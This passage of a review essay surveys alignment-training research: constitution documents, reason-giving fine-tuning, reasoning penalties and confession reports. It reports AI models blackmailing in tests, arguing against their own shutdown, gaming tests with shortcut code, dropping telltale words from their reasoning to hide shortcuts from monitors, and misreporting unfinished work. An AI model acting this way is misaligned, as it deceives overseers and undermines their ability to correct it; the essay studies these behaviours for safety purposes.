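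Teaching reasons probably explains only part of the difference on the audits. One of the models that did worse had trained on the 85 million tokens of test-like cases, which appear to include ethical reasoning. If so, the advice data generalised better partly because its situations were so unlike the tests.

### Teaching the constitution through documents

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories in which AIs behave well. Although neither was about blackmail, together they cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. That experiment began with a base model and added only generic chat training, so its figures aren't comparable with those in the table. In related experiments on a smaller model, the gains from constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

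Models trained on documents recalled the constitution more accurately, and invented less about it, than models trained on the same facts as questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suspect this is because training on unfamiliar answers teaches a model to make things up, as Schulman proposed.

A model can know the constitution without adopting it. Models that recalled more of it also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had done more than memorise the text. But they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they think themselves, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

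### Do the results hold elsewhere?

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested the idea on a much simpler habit. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked mathematics solutions that ended with a boxed answer. When they then asked it for things like gift advice, it boxed 10.3% of its answers. When every training answer opened with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%.

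That sentence gives a rule but no reason for it, so the result is weak evidence about understanding. A model that has just written that it always boxes its answers will tend to box the next one. Even a neutral sentence, stating only that the question came from a larger set of problems, raised the rate to 62.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Perhaps any fixed opening makes a question about gifts look more like the training data.

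Their other experiments used fuller explanations, written by GPT-4.1, and were closer to Anthropic's. Models trained on answers that gave explicit reasons for caring about animals showed more concern for animals than those trained on answers that gave ordinary practical reasons. The same method made a model argue harder against its own shutdown, so training on reasons can strengthen bad traits as well as good ones. GPT-4.1's explanations produced stronger traits than explanations the student model had written, but they also lowered the student's scores on difficult science questions more. In a separate experiment with a larger model, later harmless fine-tuning could erase the trained behaviour without reducing the model's abilities.

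The main evidence against the document method comes from *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, 2026). Using a model about the size of o4-mini, OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well and another on as many about AIs choosing badly, with the AIs' reasons included in both sets. It gave a third copy neither set. All three copies then had reasoning training with no safety component.

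On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. On more realistic chat tests, the two copies trained on documents scored about the same as each other and no worse than the third. On tests of agents using tools, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly.

Blackmail was an exception, since good examples helped more than bad ones. But even documents about badly behaved AIs worked better than no documents, perhaps because they made alignment more prominent. Kutasov and colleagues compared training with their stories to training without them, so the same effect could explain some of their gain. The two companies' documents also differed, in that Anthropic's described the character its model was supposed to have, while OpenAI's described AIs in general.

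Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, did include a control. They trained small add-on modules on documents about a constitution, without any harmful requests, and the modules helped models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training. Subtracting the changes produced by control training made the defence stronger, so the content of the constitution probably mattered. But turning up the modules' strength also made models less willing to help with harmless requests. Part of the effect may therefore be general reluctance, with no improvement in telling the two kinds of request apart. (Lowet belongs to Anthropic's fellowship programme, so this isn't fully independent support.)

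Anthropic's interpretability team is less optimistic than *Teaching Claude Why*. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues report the methods that worked best on particular tests, while Lindsey describes the usual outcome. Developers might also do without explanations, since *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits directly improved behaviour across domains and under adversarial prompts.

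### Applying principles the model hasn't seen

A model with judgment should also be able to follow a new principle. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five open models to draft an answer, criticise it against principles in the prompt, and revise it if necessary. They first taught the models this format by supervised fine-tuning on critiques and revisions written by GPT-4.1. They then used reinforcement learning to reward revisions that a judge model preferred to the draft. They also penalised drafts that were worse than the original model's answers, so that a model couldn't increase its reward by writing a poor draft and fixing it.

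The judge preferred the trained models' answers to those from ordinary prompting in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons that tested principles kept out of training. It preferred them to answers from models prompted to criticise and revise their own drafts in 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons. The gains extended to medicine and finance, which the training had not covered.

The models refused adversarial prompts about as often as before, but their refusals more often cited a principle, explained it and offered an alternative. A refusal that cites a principle may still be a mistake, and presentation can easily inflate judge models' scores. Bell and colleagues checked their judge against human ratings and separately found fewer serious violations, so the improvement is less likely to be purely cosmetic. They also rewarded the revision itself, not just the final answer, but the win rates don't show how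 much of the gain came from the critiques, because the drafts could also have improved.

### Penalising what a model writes

Explanations help readers judge an answer only if they report what the model did, and training can make them inaccurate. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task, such as by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

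Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout. This suggests that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often.

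If the 26% increase is a fair measure of the shortcuts themselves, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even as shortcuts became more common.

As in the calibration experiments, reinforcement learning separated form from substance even though the model had no teacher to copy. The model could reduce its penalty by dropping the telltale words, even if it kept using the shortcut. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite this result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than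 earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Rewarding an honest confession

Developers can also reward a model for admitting what it did. Such admissions could help people reviewing an AI agent's work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents whose write-ups convince reviewers that unfinished work is finished.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a report after its answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty, and that score has no effect on the reward for the answer. OpenAI's researchers, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line where culprits can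 collect a reward for reporting themselves and still keep the proceeds.

In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" after an opening sentence of 11 words. This label is a sign of checking, much like the "[3]" in the bridge example. In its confession, the model writes that it tried to alternate the lengths and failed.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them in half of all cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth. A low miss rate would also mean little if the model confessed every time, but OpenAI counted false confessions too and describes the model's reports as generally accurate.

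The most informative experiment used a weak grader that the model could fool. As training went on, the grader's scores for the main answers rose while their true accuracy fell. The confessions, scored by an equally weak grader, became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account with evidence is usually easier to produce than a convincing false one. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and hasn't tested whether the result holds with much more training.

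Confessions don't prevent bad behaviour, and most of the missed violations occurred when the model didn't recognise its mistake. For example, a model that invents a reference and treats it as real would probably not confess to it. The training might also affect ordinary answers, because it changes the weights that produce them. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting into an add-on module that stays off while the model writes its main answer. It also cites Self-Report Fine-Tuning, a 2025 method that trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. Those models then admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests.
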